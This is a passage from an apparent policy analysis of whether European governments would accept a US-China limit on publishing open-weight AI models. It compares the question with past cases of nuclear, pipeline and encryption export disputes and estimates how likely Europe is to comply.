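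Such a coalition could give Europe a reason to join a release limit, because Washington could offer partners access to its closed models in return for withholding their own covered models. Macron's wish to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes is also hard to reconcile with releasing it to everyone. But the coalition's supporters presented it partly as a way to stay ahead of China, so they would have to explain why members should follow a threshold that Beijing helped set.

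### What governments have said about safety since

In November Macron launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Nobody can shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded, so a strict reading of the promise would rule out releasing a dangerous model's weights. Mistral, which had released Large 4 eleven days earlier, presumably reads it more narrowly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also endorses AI that is "widely available to all".

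Macron's more specific proposals do not include a limit on releases. After talks with about 50 participants, including heads of government and leaders of AI laboratories, he named three priorities: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). Soon afterwards he praised Mistral and said that AI needs checking just as toys do, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Under EU law, toy makers can usually certify their own products against common standards, and the authorities remove unsafe ones from sale. A similar system for AI would resemble the AI Act. On 3 December Macron urged Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026).

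Britain also seems not to have taken a public position on withholding open models. It made commitments on both AI safety and AI adoption in the G7 ministerial declaration of May 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests Chinese open models jointly with its American counterpart, so British ministers would probably see the evidence behind a threshold before most other Europeans. In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which France, Germany and China supported. The United States might therefore find Britain easier to persuade than France.

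The United States and China have not proposed a limit, so European governments have had little to react to. European governments have also had no part in the two countries' talks. After the September summit in Washington, the economist Alicia García Herrero wrote that neither power intended to slow down and that Europe was "not part of the conversation" (*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, 2026).

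### Who could decide for the EU

The EU's member states disagreed in 2026 over a much weaker proposal, the US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure the supply chain for AI. France and several other countries asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom over export controls and foreign investment, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France called the alliance "colonisation". Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining and wanted a united front toward Washington (Euronews (2026)). The Commission established that the Pax Silica declaration was not legally binding, and the question went to the member states' ambassadors.

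The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), only 13 days after the order against Anthropic. Anger at Washington therefore did not stop Europe from joining an American initiative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* presents the episode as evidence of European division, and of a habit of aligning with Washington when countries have built no framework of their own. But signing the non-binding declaration required very little of the EU.

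In November the United States proposed widening Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to the proposal's vague definitions, its risks to their regulatory autonomy and its use of the word "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The last objection would matter for a release limit, because a text that used "superintelligence" in the Trump administration's broad sense could cover far more models than Europeans expected.

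The form of a European commitment would determine who had to agree.

| Form | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | The Commission signs after the Council approves | Weeks |
| National export order | One government | Weeks |
| Addition to the EU export list | The Commission, unless the Council or the Parliament objects | Five months or more |
| New EU law | The Council and the Parliament, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months to several years |
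| Treaty | The Council, usually with the Parliament's consent | Probably more than a year |

The Commission cannot commit the EU by itself. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission needs the Council's approval to sign even a non-binding agreement with another country. The lower estimate of how long a new law would take is based on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect in July 2026. The AI Act took more than three years.

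The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and national authorities enforce export controls. If France wanted Mistral to withhold a model, it could therefore act without waiting for the other members. If France opposed the limit, the others could outvote it on a new EU law where the Council decides by qualified majority, as it usually does, but they would still depend partly on French officials to enforce an export control.

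Macron will probably not be the French president who has to decide. He cannot stand again in the election due in spring 2027, and on the earlier estimates Europe will not have an open model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 until at least August of that year.

### France and the test ban, 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they wanted other countries to sign too. John F. Kennedy offered to discuss technical help that would make such tests unnecessary for France, but Charles de Gaulle refused. France had tested only atomic bombs, while the three negotiators already had hydrogen bombs and the treaty let them keep their arsenals.

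France never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1968 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. It stopped after years of protest, including a case that Australia and New Zealand brought at the International Court of Justice. By then it was ready to test underground. West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons programme to protect, signed the treaty within weeks.

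This case resembles a release limit because the leading countries agree to give up something that a country behind them still wants, and they settle the terms without that country. Kennedy's failure also shows that an offer of access does not always work. But France needed tests to build its bomb, whereas Mistral could keep training and selling covered models under a limit on publication. France also believed that its survival might depend on the bomb, and no European government has attached that much importance to publishing a model.

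### Nuclear exports in the 1970s

France was more cooperative about nuclear exports. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States then invited the main exporters, including France, West Germany and the Soviet Union, to talks in London. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it attended on condition that the talks stay confidential.

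France and West Germany used the negotiations to weaken the rules, resisting an American proposal to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The suppliers' 1977 guidelines called for "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology but did not ban its sale. France accepted the guidelines and later helped to tighten them.

Meanwhile the United States was trying to stop specific sales of reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. France had agreed to sell plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea cancelled its order in 1976 under American pressure, so France did not have to decide whether to go through with that sale. That December France said it would sell no more reprocessing plants but would honour its contract with Pakistan. It backed out of that contract in 1978, after Pakistan rejected a modified design that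 would have been harder to use for weapons.

West Germany faced the same demand over its nuclear agreement with Brazil, but kept the agreement. It covered up to eight reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing, and was worth billions of dollars to German industry. The government did promise not to export any more reprocessing plants. France had much less money at stake in Pakistan and more reason to worry about the buyer.

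These governments were licensing sales to a known customer and could stop a project that took years to build, whereas publishing weights makes them available to everyone within hours. The Pakistani case closely resembles publishing weights in one respect, because the French company had handed over most of its plans before the cancellation and Pakistan could use them in its own programme.

### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

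Western European governments jointly defied Washington over a pipeline that would bring them Soviet gas. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences. The legal claim behind this extension was similar to today's foreign direct product rule.

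France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to ship its compressors. Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to make British manufacturers fulfil their contracts, and Italy and West Germany also supported their companies. Washington cut several of these companies off from American goods or technology. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, citing an agreement with the allies to study East–West trade. France immediately denied that it was party to any agreement.

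The Europeans had jobs, contracts and energy supplies at stake, and they did not share Reagan's view of the danger. They also resented bearing the cost while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. A release limit would avoid part of that complaint, because it would also bind American developers. But if Anthropic and OpenAI could sell access to models that Mistral could not publish, Europeans might again think that Washington had protected its own exporters.

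### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption is the closest technical parallel, because people can copy it as they can copy open-weight models. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption and urged other countries to adopt key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys so that the police can read their messages.

Most European governments did not follow the United States on key escrow. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, declined to endorse it in its 1997 guidelines, and the European Commission expressed doubts the same year. France had strict domestic controls but announced in January 1999 that it would drop most of them. Germany went furthest, declaring that anyone could use encryption freely. Its economics ministry also helped pay for GnuPG, a free encryption program that the German developer Werner Koch had published worldwide.

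The same governments nevertheless accepted an export limit in December 1998, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. They exempted software in the public domain, so Europe remained a haven for free encryption software. Just over a year later, the United States relaxed most of its own controls.

European negotiators could seek the same exemption in a release limit, but exempting open-weight models would defeat the limit's purpose. They had good reason to want encryption to spread, since it mainly protects its users. But a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and nobody yet knows which side gains more.

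### Fear, cost and a seat at the negotiation

| Case | Shared American fear? | Cost of complying | Seat at the negotiation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, test ban | No | High | No | Refused |
| Nuclear supplier guidelines | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Joined |
| France, plant for Pakistan | Increasingly | Low | Bilateral talks | Gave way |
| West Germany, deal with Brazil | Partly | High | Bilateral talks | Refused |
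| Siberian pipeline | No | High | No | Refused |
| Key escrow | Divided | High | Yes | Refused |
| Encryption export limit | Partly | Low | Yes | Joined |

The burden of complying best fits the results. European governments refused whenever that burden was heavy and went along when it was not. Taking part in the negotiations did not guarantee agreement, as key escrow shows, but it let them reduce the burden until they could accept it. Shared fear had a similar effect, since France gave up the Pakistani sale only after it had come to doubt Pakistan's intentions.

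If this pattern holds, there is a fair chance that Europe would join a narrow release limit. Mistral could still sell covered models privately, so Europe would directly give up far less than it would have with the pipeline or the French bomb. The indirect loss could be larger, because European companies and governments could no longer fall back on future Chinese open models.

Seven cases cannot support a precise forecast. Three ended in compliance. If the cases were independent and equally relevant, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would give a (3 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 44 percent, chance of compliance next time. The 90 percent range is about 19 to 71 percent, assuming all compliance rates were equally likely beforehand. The true uncertainty is larger because the nuclear export cases involved the same governments in the same few years, as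 did the two encryption cases.

Hindsight may also have influenced the ratings in the table, since it is easier to rate a cost as high when one knows that a government refused to bear it. There are also fewer cases than the eight possible combinations of the three factors, each of which can be present or absent. The comparison can suggest what European governments would ask about a limit, but it cannot measure how much weight they would give to each answer. In most of the cases, the United States was an ally asking for help against the Soviet Union or the spread of nuclear weapons. Europe has never faced a joint demand from Washington and Beijing over a technology like AI.

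### Terms that Europe might accept

European governments would probably first ask for a say in where the threshold was set and whether it rose as frontier models improved. They would also want the test results behind it, because they would need that evidence to defend a restriction in court.

Finding a forum for a wider negotiation would be difficult. MacCarthy and Schonander want both the G7 idea of a US-led coalition and China's new AI cooperation organisation to stay separate from the US-China dialogue. Baker reports that the Chinese organisation has 29 founding members, most of them from the Global South. Europeans would hardly see either body as neutral. A wider negotiation would also need American consent, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

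Access to the withheld models would be the most valuable thing Washington could offer, and the hardest to guarantee. After June, Europeans know that the US government can end access within days. They might ask for a notice period, or for copies of the weights on secure servers in Europe that would keep running during a dispute. American companies would worry about theft, and each additional copy would make a leak more likely. A smaller offer, such as access for public AI safety institutes and the operators of power grids and hospitals, would be easier to agree on but would not replace the open models European businesses had lost.

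Europeans might also insist that the limit lapse once someone else had published a comparable model. Otherwise, they would be withholding models when attackers could already download similar ones elsewhere.

The 1982 pipeline dispute suggests that European governments would protest loudly if Washington and Beijing simply announced a limit and threatened anyone who broke it. Open defiance would be harder now. In 1982, governments could order companies to deliver goods that customers had paid for, but they could hardly order Mistral to give away its best model. They could promise to protect Mistral if it published, but the company might still withhold the model to keep its chips and its access to dollars.
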